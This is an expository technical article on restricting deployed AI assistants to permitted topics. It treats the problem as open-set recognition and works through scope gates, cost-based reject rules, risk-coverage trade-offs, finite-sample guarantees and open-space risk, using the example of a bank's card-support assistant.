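# Scope limits for deployed assistants as an open-set recognition problem

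## What it means to limit an assistant to certain topics

A scope limit restricts what a deployed AI assistant will talk about. Businesses build such assistants on large language models, general-purpose systems that can write verse, debug code and explain tax law, but many of these businesses want only a small part of that range. The business or person who deploys the assistant, called the operator, defines its scope (the set of requests it is meant to answer) in a scope rule. The operator can list the allowed topics but not every request to decline, because those include everything else a person might type. Machine-learning researchers study the same difficulty as open-set recognition, which means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting inputs from classes that never appeared in training.

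Take a bank that puts a card-support assistant on its website. The scope rule allows lost cards, card payments and card fees, and tells the assistant to decline everything else. Customers send it these requests:

- "I left my card on a train. How do I block it?" This is plainly in scope.
- "Write me a poem about autumn." This is a far out-of-scope request, since neither its topic nor its wording resembles anything the rule allows.
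- "What would a 20-year mortgage cost me?" The rule excludes this one too, but it is a near out-of-scope request: it comes from a bank customer and uses the same vocabulary of rates, fees and payments.
- "Is my annual card fee tax-deductible?" Here the rule gives no clear verdict. The subject is a card fee, but the answer is tax advice.

An assistant limited to card questions commits a scope violation if it quotes a mortgage rate, and a false refusal if it turns away a customer who has lost a card. When it declines a request, which is called abstention, it can refuse outright, redirect the customer or ask a question. Customers can also reword a mortgage question as a disguised request, such as "I'd make my mortgage payments by card, so what would they be over 20 years?", which looks like a card question but still asks for a mortgage quote.

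### How operators impose scope

The easiest method is to put the scope rule in the system prompt, which the operator writes and the model processes before the user's messages. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sentence prompt that opens "You are an assistant who only answers requests related to Sentiment Analysis" and then prescribes a stock reply to everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such assistants, uses longer prompts that include a role, allowed and forbidden behaviours, defences against users who try to override the prompt, a fallback reply and sample exchanges. These prompts work only if the model gives the operator's text priority over the user's, which model developers aim for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a recipe-app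 assistant that responds to a request for sports news by offering cooking tips. The app's prompt never mentions sports, but OpenAI counts the request as a breach of the prompt's spirit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, also lets operators confine the model to their core use case. If a prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, the model should by default help within the spirit of the prompt. It should also always tell users what it cannot help with.

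A gate is a separate filter that decides whether a request reaches the assistant. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (2026) describes one built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which permits, redirects or blocks each message before it reaches the assistant. *Fence* (2026) trains small language models to act as gates. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the numbers that one layer of the assistant's own model computes while processing a request and feed them to a linear classifier, which scores how foreign the request is. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the gate blocks the request before the model writes an answer. Some gates use the operator's documents instead. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) retrieves passages for each request, converts the request and passages into vectors, and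 rejects the request if their average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) is below 0.3.

Operators who can change the model itself can train it to decline. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. For their training data, Yunis and colleagues pair each request from an allowed task with a proper answer and each request from a disallowed task with "I cannot answer that." Even if the bank collected thousands of disallowed requests, including mortgage questions and requests for poems and recipes, it would have only a sample of what customers might send. The experiments by Yunis and colleagues test whether the model also declines kinds of request outside that sample.

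An output check inspects the draft answer. The railway assistant runs one with a stricter threshold of 0.5. Such a check could help the bank in the tax case, because a reply about deductible expenses is easier to recognize as tax advice than the question, which looks like one about card fees. However, the bank pays to generate the reply even if the check then rejects it.

### Why operators want limits

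The most obvious reason to limit an assistant's topics is cost. Li and colleagues give the example of a shop's assistant for orders and returns that receives questions about medicine or insurance plans. Answering them uses computing power on requests the service does not support, and the answers may be unreliable.

Liability matters more in regulated trades. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) considers an assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. A user asks it to recommend a treatment. Even a correct reply could breach regulatory boundaries or professional norms, so better accuracy does not remove the risk. The bank is in a similar position in the many countries that regulate mortgage advice.

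Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control. They treat this as a warning of costlier failures such as the Air Canada case, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 for its chatbot's wrong account of a fare policy. The analogy is loose because the customer had asked about the airline's own fares, which any airline would place in scope, so a topic limit would not have stopped the answer. Still, the case shows that a company may be liable for what its assistant tells a customer, which is a reason to keep the number of subjects small.

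Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. Yunis and colleagues mention shopping assistants that give coding advice. The advice may be good, but it appears under the shop's name, and customers may assume the shop stands behind it. In a related example from Askell and Carlsmith, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather but does not explain why. A new employee given that instruction would probably guess that the airline does not want to appear to predict delays. Scope rules often omit their reasons, which matters when a request is close to the limit of what the rule allows.

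### Closed sets and open sets

A closed-set classifier assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes in its training data. Suppose the bank trains one on its three topics. For any request x the classifier computes three probabilities,

p(lost card | x) + p(payment | x) + p(fee | x) = 1,

and picks the largest. The mortgage question has to go somewhere, and it might come out as 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, a confident verdict of "fee". No probability is left for "none of these". Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, a survey of the field, trace the error to the way such classifiers divide the entire space of possible inputs among the known classes, so that an unknown input always lands in some class's territory, often with high confidence.

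An open-set classifier has one more output, "unknown", and must both sort known inputs correctly and reject the rest. It does this by drawing tighter borders around the known classes, which lowers open-space risk, the share of the accepted region that lies far from any training example.

For an assistant, the known classes are the allowed topics, the unknown classes are all other requests, and rejection is declining. Yunis and colleagues write the task as a function. Let Q be the set of all possible requests and D the subset that the operator allows. For a request in D, the function returns a text; for a request in Q \ D, the rest of Q, it returns a rejection symbol. The bank describes only D, which also determines Q \ D. They also require the text to be good, a condition that ordinary classification lacks. An assistant that declines every request for a poem but has become worse at explaining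 card fees has failed at the task.

The fit with open-set recognition is imperfect in one respect, because a request can fall outside the assistant's scope and still be familiar to the model. A classifier trained only on pictures of cats and dogs has no training data on giraffes, but the language model behind the bank's assistant was trained on many examples of text about mortgages and poems about autumn, and can handle both. A gate that checks for signs of the model's uncertainty may therefore find none, even when the scope rule clearly excludes the request.

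Much of the work on language models borrows the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" (ID and OOD) from a neighbouring field, out-of-distribution detection, although this subject needs "in-scope" and "out-of-scope". Barcina-Blanco and colleagues point to two differences between that field and open-set recognition. First, some out-of-distribution methods train on examples of foreign inputs, which strict open-set recognition rules out. Second, open-set researchers usually test by splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes, while out-of-distribution researchers use entirely different datasets as the foreign inputs. For scope limits, the first kind of test tends to produce out-of-scope requests that are near the permitted topics, and the second kind produces requests that are far from them, so results from the two are not interchangeable.

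### Why this differs from refusing harmful requests

Limiting an assistant to certain topics differs from training it to decline unsafe requests, which language models already do. Yunis and colleagues point out that a safety-trained model should answer nearly everything and refuse a comparatively small set of requests, whereas a scoped assistant should answer a small set and decline nearly everything else. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* fits the safety half of this description, with "a relatively small set of non-overridable rules" beside a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. A developer can write down the main kinds of dangerous request, collect examples of each and train against them. The bank has no such list of requests to decline, and it can't use harm to tell requests apart, because the poem and the mortgage question are both harmless.

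Testing has the same problem. Lei and colleagues say there are too many possible out-of-scope requests to test them all, so they use a sample of 3,351 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Results on that sample are better evidence of how an assistant handles exam questions than of how it handles what bank customers type.

The disallowed set contains far more possible requests than the allowed set, but it may make up only a small fraction of the messages received, because most people who open a card-support chat presumably want help with a card.

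### Measuring a scope limit

An assistant's acceptance rate is the share of in-scope requests that it answers, and its refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope requests that it declines. Say a bank tests its card assistant with 200 card questions and 100 requests on other subjects, and the assistant answers 190 of the card questions and declines 80 of the other requests. The acceptance rate is 95%, so 5% of the in-scope requests end in false refusals. The refusal rate is 80%, so 20% of the out-of-scope requests end in scope violations. Neither rate is enough on its own, because an assistant that answers everything has a perfect acceptance rate and one that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. Lei and colleagues combine the rates in a harmonic mean, 2 × AR × RR / (AR + RR), which gives the bank's assistant about 87% and both of those extreme assistants zero. Coverage and selective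 risk, by contrast, are measured on the mixed stream of requests. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and selective risk is its average error on that share.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well a gate keeps an assistant on topic. The off-topic test in *Fence* contains 154 requests that a gate should pass and 46 that it should stop, so a gate that stops nothing is right 77% of the time. An untrained small model also scored 77%, and the version trained as a gate scored 76%. On macro F1, an average that gives both classes equal weight, the trained gate scored higher, with 0.66 against 0.44 for the untrained model. A gate that stops nothing would also get 0.44.

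A gate produces a score, so its two rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random out-of-scope request scores as more foreign than a random in-scope one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. An operator must still pick a threshold, so researchers often report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. This is the share of in-scope requests the gate wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of out-of-scope ones.

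A gate can have a high AUROC and still reject many in-scope requests. In one comparison on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, the gate of Li and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.958, but when set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, it also rejected 18% of in-scope ones. The gate did much worse in other tests in the same paper.

FPR@95 is also easy to misread because papers define it in two ways. Li and colleagues treat out-of-scope requests as the positive class, the one to detect. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) instead treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted when the system keeps 95% of in-distribution ones. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification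 of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without noting the change.

The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different values. Suppose 90 of 100 out-of-scope requests score as more foreign than every card question, while the other 10 are disguised and score as less foreign than any of them. The gate must reject every card question to catch 95 of the 100, so the loss is 100%. But it can keep 95% of the card questions while letting through only the 10 disguised requests, so the leak is 10%. AUROC is 0.90 under either convention, as long as the score is reversed when the labels are swapped. Anyone comparing FPR@95 across papers therefore needs to check which class is positive in each one.

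## The trade-off between answering and refusing

A stricter threshold prevents some scope violations but causes more false refusals. The operator should set the threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often customers send out-of-scope requests.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a scope violation costs the bank A, a false refusal costs it R, and a correct decision costs nothing. Let q be the probability that a particular request is out of scope. Answering it then has an expected cost of qA, and declining it has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. The assistant should answer when

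qA ≤ (1 − q)R, which is the same as q ≤ R / (A + R).

If an unauthorized mortgage quote does four times as much harm as turning away a customer with a card question, then A = 4, R = 1 and the limit is 0.2. The assistant should decline a request that has a 25% chance of being out of scope, even though it is probably a card question. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the bank doesn't have to measure them in money.

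This reasoning goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and related its error rate to its rejection rate. In Chow's model, as restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), every rejection carries the same penalty, whether or not the system would have been right. If the bank applied a penalty of R = 1 to every refusal, including correct ones, its assistant would answer whenever qA ≤ R, which raises the limit on q from 0.2 to 0.25. An operator therefore has to decide whether a correct refusal, such as politely declining to write a poem, should carry a penalty.

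Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to factual questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ points for a correct answer, deducts τ for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining, so answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct is above τ. At τ = 0.8, a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one gains, as in the bank's case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold in a test's instructions, for example 0.9 with a penalty of 9 points for a mistake.

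Stating a threshold does not ensure that a model applies it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first tested Gemma 27B without a threshold, and the model tended to answer whenever its confidence was above 38.6%, including many answers that were more likely wrong than right. When the prompt did state a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. The experiment tested confidence in answers, not scope, but it suggests that if an operator's system prompt states how bad each kind of error is, the model will only roughly apply the threshold this implies.

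The rule also needs an accurate q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, the bank's gate might overestimate q for questions about card fees because they share many words with mortgage questions. A higher threshold for fee questions would correct for this.

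### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

Many operators cannot say what a false refusal costs. They can instead look at the coverage and selective risk that the system achieves at each threshold. To write these as formulas, let c(x) be 1 if the system answers request x and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ(x) be the loss from answering, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

coverage = E[c(x)] and selective risk = E[ℓ(x)·c(x)] / E[c(x)],

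where E is the average over all requests. Declining the most doubtful requests lowers both numbers, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every level of coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measured two such curves on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One system was an ordinary neural network that declined when its highest class probability fell below a threshold. The other, SelectiveNet, learned to classify and to decline in the same training run. Their selective risks were:

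| Coverage | Ordinary network with a threshold | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

The entries in a column are points on one curve, and moving between them takes only a change of threshold. The right-hand column follows a better curve than the middle one. At 80% coverage, the ordinary network makes about 84 errors on 8,000 photographs and SelectiveNet makes about 69, so SelectiveNet is more accurate while declining the same number of photographs. In this experiment, the threshold made far more difference than the choice of system.

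To reduce scope violations without increasing false refusals, a bank has to change how its gate ranks requests, because rescaling the gate's scores will not improve the trade-off curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts inputs exactly in order of correctness. It finds that the usual calibration methods, which adjust scores so that 0.2 means a 20% probability, rarely change the order of the inputs and so do little to close the gap. Calibration still helps the bank find the point on the curve given by Chow's rule.

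Refusing more inputs sometimes hardly reduces the risk, which makes the curve nearly flat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested classifiers of toxic text on a mixture of familiar text and text from other, similar datasets. Refusing inputs according to Energy, a standard score for detecting foreign inputs, hardly reduced the risk on any of four pairs of datasets. Using a language model trained on synthetic examples of foreign text instead reduced it substantially. If the bank's gate performed as Energy did in these tests, a stricter threshold would turn away customers with almost no reduction in risk.

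A curve can also improve because the model gives better answers, which lowers the selective risk on factual questions but does not reduce scope violations. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that most of the apparent advantage of models trained to abstain comes from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

Once an operator has a curve, it can set a target on either axis: the highest coverage that keeps selective risk below a limit, or the lowest selective risk that keeps coverage above a minimum. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that both targets lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs. The system ranks inputs by expected error and answers those below a cut-off, choosing randomly between ties if necessary. Because a risk target limits the average error, the cut-off for each input can be well above it. If 90 of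 100 requests each have a 1% chance of error and the other 10 each have a 30% chance, the average is 3.9%. An operator with a 5% target can answer all of them, including the ten risky ones.

### How the mix of requests changes the result

A gate's acceptance and refusal rates do not determine how many of its decisions are right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are out of scope. Say the bank's gate accepts 98% of in-scope requests and refuses 90% of out-of-scope ones, and customers send 10,000 requests:

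| | 5% out of scope | 30% out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests answered | 9,310 | 6,860 |
| False refusals | 190 | 140 |
| Out-of-scope requests declined | 450 | 2,700 |
| Scope violations | 50 | 300 |
| False refusals as a share of refusals | 30% | 5% |
| Violations as a share of answers | 0.5% | 4.2% |

In the first column, the gate refused 640 customers, 190 of whom had asked a proper card question, so it looks clumsy judged by its refusals. Its answers look excellent, with 50 violations in 9,360. In the second column, violations are about eight times as common among the same gate's answers.

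At a low enough base rate, the gate does more harm than good. With A = 4 and R = 1, the mistakes in the first column give a total loss of 50 × 4 + 190 = 390, compared with 2,000 if the assistant answered everything. But if only 50 of the 10,000 requests were out of scope, the gate would let 5 through and wrongly refuse 199 card questions, for a loss of 5 × 4 + 199 = 219, compared with 200 for answering everything. The two options break even at a base rate of about 0.55%.

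The base rate enters Chow's rule through q. Let π be the base rate, and let g be the density ratio of a request, meaning how many times as common it is among out-of-scope requests as among in-scope ones. By Bayes' theorem,

q / (1 − q) = g × π / (1 − π).

With the bank's costs, the assistant should answer when these odds are at most R/A, or 1/4. The density ratio g can then be as high as 4.75 when 5% of requests are out of scope, but only 0.58 when 30% are. A request with g = 2 has a q of about 10% in the first month, when the bank should answer it, and 46% in the second, when it should decline. If the bank keeps the same threshold on g while the mix changes, the threshold will be wrong most of the time.

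### Declining foreign requests and likely errors together

Up to this point, the only error was to answer an out-of-scope request. The bank's assistant can also get a card question wrong, for example by quoting last year's fee, and it would do better to pass such a question to a member of staff. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, work out the best way to decline both kinds of request. They look for the system that minimizes

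(1 − α) × (average error on the in-scope requests it answers) + α × (share of out-of-scope requests it answers)

while it answers at least a share t of in-scope requests. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the relative cost of answering an out-of-scope request, and t is the minimum acceptance rate. For α below 1, the best system gives each request the score

s(x) = r(x) + [α·t / (1 − α)] · g(x)

and answers it if the score is below a cut-off. Here r(x) is the expected error of the answer if x is an in-scope request, and g(x) is the density ratio again.

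The formula for s(x) follows from how much accepting a request adds to the objective. If the system answers exactly a share t of the in-scope requests, its average error is its total error divided by t. Each unit of in-scope probability accepted at x therefore adds (1 − α)·r(x)/t to the first term of the objective. It also adds α·g(x) to the second term, because the system accepts g(x) units of out-of-scope probability with each in-scope unit. Multiplying the sum by the constant t/(1 − α) gives s(x). Since the score is proportional to what accepting x adds to the objective, the system minimizes the objective by answering the requests with the lowest scores first until it reaches the required acceptance rate.

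Take three requests to the bank, with α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, so that the bracket equals 0.9:

| Request | r | g | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I block my card?" | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| "Why did I pay two fees on one refund in euros?" | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| "What would a 20-year mortgage cost me?" | 0.05 | 2 | 1.85 |

With any cut-off between 0.14 and 0.39, the assistant answers the first request and declines the other two. A cut-off on r alone cannot do this, because the blocking question and the mortgage question both have an r of 0.05. A cut-off on g alone also fails, because it treats the two card questions alike.

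The order of the last two requests depends on the operator's priorities. If α is 0.1, the bracket falls to 0.1 and the scores become 0.06, 0.31 and 0.25, so the assistant should now decline the refund question before the mortgage question. The gate has to estimate r and g separately so that each operator can weight them, because one number fixed in advance cannot suit both operators.

This objective does not include the base rate π. Franc and colleagues see this as an advantage, because operators rarely know π and it often changes. The drawback is that the system does not become more lenient when out-of-scope requests are rare. At a base rate of 5%, Chow's rule with A = 4 and R = 1 would let the mortgage question through.

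*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) solves an earlier version of the problem, which limits the share of all requests that the system may decline. The base rate matters a great deal in that version. If the limit is 10% and 3,000 of 10,000 requests are out of scope, the assistant can decline only 1,000 and must answer at least 2,000 that it should decline. The best rule again adds a term for expected error to a term for the density ratio. It becomes Chow's rule if answering out-of-scope requests carries no penalty, and a plain threshold on g if errors on in-scope requests carry no penalty.

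Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that any threshold on a classifier's confidence disagrees with the best rule in some cases. Suppose a request has a 90% probability of being about mortgages, 8% of being about card fees, and 1% each for payments and lost cards. A closed-set classifier for the three card topics rescales the three card probabilities to add up to 1, which gives fees a confidence of 80%. A second request has a 1% probability of being about mortgages and 33% for each card topic, so the classifier's highest confidence is about 33%. A gate that requires 50% confidence would pass the mortgage question and block the card question.

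### Estimating the joint rule

An operator has to estimate both r and g. For an ordinary classifier, one minus the highest class probability is a simple estimate of r. The density ratio g is harder to estimate because it depends on what people send when they go out of scope, and Franc and colleagues prove that in-scope examples alone are not generally enough to estimate it. Their method, POSCOD, trains a classifier to distinguish a sample of in-scope inputs from an unlabelled mixture of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs, such as a deployed system's request log. An input that is relatively more common in the log than in the in-scope sample is more likely to be out of scope, and correcting the classifier's output for the in-scope part of the log gives an estimate of g.

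They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with foreign photographs from several other collections. They measured performance by the objective above with α = 0.5, averaged over all minimum acceptance rates, where lower is better. On SSB-hard, confidence alone scored 17.5%, the estimated density ratio alone 14.3%, and the two combined 6.4%. When they replaced their estimate of g with existing scores for foreign inputs, the three best combinations scored between 17.4% and 18.7%, about the same as confidence alone. The formula therefore helps little without a good estimate of g. POSCOD also had the advantage of training on photographs from the same foreign collection as the test. A bank can get a similar advantage from a recent chat log, but it has no such log before it launches its assistant.

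A log with few out-of-scope requests makes g harder to estimate. The density of a request in the log, relative to its density among in-scope requests, is πg + (1 − π). If half the log were out of scope, as in the ImageNet experiment, the bank's mortgage question would have a relative density of 1.5 and its blocking question 0.55, which are easy to tell apart. With a 5% share, the values would be 1.05 and 0.955, and a modest error could reverse their order. Franc and colleagues report that their results hold for a wide range of shares, but those results are for image data.

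The two methods of Narasimhan and colleagues show that a log's usefulness depends on whether it resembles later traffic. Both are plug-in estimators, which replace the unknown quantities in the best rule with estimates. The first combines existing scores and needs only in-scope data. The second learns its estimates from in-scope data and a mixed log. When the foreign images in the log came from the same collection as those in the test, and made up only 10% of the log, the second method had the lowest joint risk of all the methods on five of seven collections. When they came from different collections, the better of two versions of the first method beat the second in seven of ten comparisons. For a bank, this suggests that a log helps with the kinds of stray request it already contains, but that training on it can be worse than having no log when customers make other kinds.

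A simpler alternative is to put separate thresholds on the two scores and answer only if a request passes both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared this with a single threshold on confidence, counting every accepted foreign input as an error. With the best second score on ImageNet, the average selective risk fell from 9.8% to 7.7% when the foreign images were far from the known classes, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were near. Among out-of-scope requests, customers seem most likely to send the near ones, such as the bank's mortgage question.

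Even these gains come partly from the measure, which uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so two thresholds can never score lower than one. In a fairer trial, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds with one foreign collection and tested them with a very different one. Two thresholds reached an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for the two single thresholds. The best pair for the test data would have reached 31.9, so the unfamiliar foreign data lowered the score by more than the second threshold raised it.

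*Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes the opposite view and argues for a single score, the ratio of an input's likelihood among correct predictions to its likelihood among wrong ones. This avoids having to separate foreign inputs from difficult ones. It could work for scope limits only if the operator labels every out-of-scope answer as wrong, however good it is. The operator would then need examples of out-of-scope requests again, and the labels would fix the relative weight of the two errors.

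### Guarantees from a limited sample

The calculations above use true rates, but an operator can only estimate them from a sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that a threshold chosen on training data to give 75% coverage gave only 64% on new photographs. They corrected this by choosing the threshold on a separate sample, which needs no labels because coverage depends only on whether the system answers. For a separate sample of 1,000 requests, their formula gives 95% confidence that the true coverage is within about 4.3 percentage points of the target.

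Selective risk takes more work to measure, since someone has to judge each answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the measurement error for a threshold fixed in advance. With n answered requests, the probability that the measured risk is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). By this bound, the operator needs about 18,400 judged answers to be 95% sure of an error below one percentage point. A very strict threshold leaves few answers to judge, so its measured risk is especially unreliable.

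Operators usually try several thresholds and keep the one that performs best on a sample, which favours thresholds whose measured error is low by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore computes an upper confidence bound on the error at each threshold and selects the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that a published method can exceed its target error rate because its safety margin is too small. For a target of 20% errors, the method adds 0.8 to a running total for each wrong answer it would accept and subtracts 0.2 for each right one. It then picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. The total goes up and down as the threshold loosens,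 so the method can pick a threshold where the total is low only by chance. In an exact calculation with 25 calibration examples, the true error rate was 20.8%, a small excess that still disproves the guarantee.

The corrected method starts from a strict threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it by a limited number of steps. This can greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers. With the same 20% target, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and got 7.8% of those wrong. Under the uncorrected method, it answered nearly all the questions and got 16.0% wrong. On TriviaQA, which has open questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% of questions under the corrected method and 34.7% under the uncorrected one. The guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations, so the error rate at an operator's particular threshold may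 still exceed the target.

An assistant can easily achieve low selective risk by answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify three things at once: an upper limit on selective risk, a lower limit on coverage, and a lower limit on the value of the answers minus a penalty for abstaining. If no threshold meets the limits on risk and coverage, the procedure returns "INFEASIBLE", and the operator then needs to improve the gate, collect more data or relax a limit. Their risk bound accounts for the variance of the errors, which helps when errors are rare. Suppose the bank compares 20 thresholds, wants 95% confidence, and measures the same rates as in the 5% column above. By their formula, it would need about 800 labelled requests to certify that violations make up at most 5% of answers, and about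 14,000 to certify at most 1%.

These certificates assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample, and Yu and Liu make no claim if the distribution shifts. The bank could certify a limit of 1% while 5% of requests are out of scope, then see violations rise to 4.2% of answers when that share reaches 30%. Limits on the acceptance rate and the refusal rate would still hold after that change, because the bank measures each rate on only one kind of request, either in scope or out of scope. But these limits would also fail if customers began to send kinds of out-of-scope request that were not in the sample.

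## Why unanticipated requests are hard to reject

A bank that has collected mortgage questions can measure how many of them its gate lets through, but it cannot do this for kinds of request that nobody there has thought of. The gate still accepts or rejects these requests, and its decision depends on how it treats parts of the input space where it had no training examples. Most mathematical results on such decisions are negative, but they also identify the assumptions that make a guarantee possible.

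### Open-space risk

A gate usually converts a request into a vector x, which places it at a point in a space. The training examples fill part of that space. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the region far from all of them open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class there. To measure how much a classifier does so anyway, let f(x) be 1 if it accepts x as a member of a known class and 0 otherwise. Let O be the open space and S a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The open-space risk is

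R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

or the accepted volume in open space divided by the whole accepted volume. If the bank's gate accepts a region of volume 10, and only 2 units of it are near a card question from the training data, the risk is 0.8. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, make "near" precise by drawing a ball of fixed radius around every training example. Everything outside the balls is open space.

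A gate could bring this risk down to zero by accepting only requests that are almost identical to its examples, but it would then turn away most new card questions. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as the search for the f that minimizes

R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ is a weight. A large λ favours a gate that gets its training examples right, and a small λ favours one with tight borders.

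The formula uses volume because nobody knows the probability of each kind of request in open space. This makes it a crude guide for an operator, since a huge region that the gate accepts may never receive a customer request, while a tiny one may receive many mortgage questions. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as only one possible definition.

### Confidence far from the examples

An ordinary classifier has a high open-space risk because its confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes. Suppose the bank's gate reduces each request to a single number x. In the training data, lost-card questions lie between −1.5 and −0.5 and fee questions between 0.5 and 1.5. A logistic classifier might estimate the probability of a fee question as

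p(fee | x) = sigmoid(2x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

The estimated probability that a request is about fees is 0.5 at x = 0, halfway between the topics, and 0.88 at x = 1, in the middle of the fee questions. At x = 10, where the bank has no examples, it is 0.999999998.

If the gate passes every request whose more likely topic has a probability of at least 0.8, it blocks only the doubtful requests between x = −0.69 and x = 0.69 and accepts everything farther out, without limit. Between −10 and 10, about 91% of the range it accepts lies beyond the training examples, and between −100 and 100 about 99% does. Raising the threshold to 0.9 moves the cut-offs to about ±1.1, so the gate blocks a customer's typical fee question at x = 1 but still accepts a request at x = 10.

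If the only probabilities available are those of the known classes, Chow's rule handles inputs that are ambiguous between those classes but leaves an infinite region of open space labelled as known, as Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*.

Neural networks can behave in the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from linear steps and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually stays in one region. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate pulls ahead and its probability approaches 1. This happens in almost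 every direction under a mild condition on the network, and neither a reject option nor rescaling the scores prevents it.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, or to text vectors rescaled to a fixed length.

Some other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples. Bendale and Boult show that a threshold on a sum of scores that fall with distance from the training data can reduce open-space risk to any chosen level, but they do not guarantee that the gate will then accept many new inputs of the known classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative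 Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network, designed to dominate the original classes far from the training data.

The slab proposed by Scheirer and colleagues is only a partial solution. It adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts only what lies between the two. In the bank's one-dimensional example, this would limit the region for fee questions at both ends. In two or more dimensions, however, the slab still extends infinitely in the directions parallel to its boundaries.

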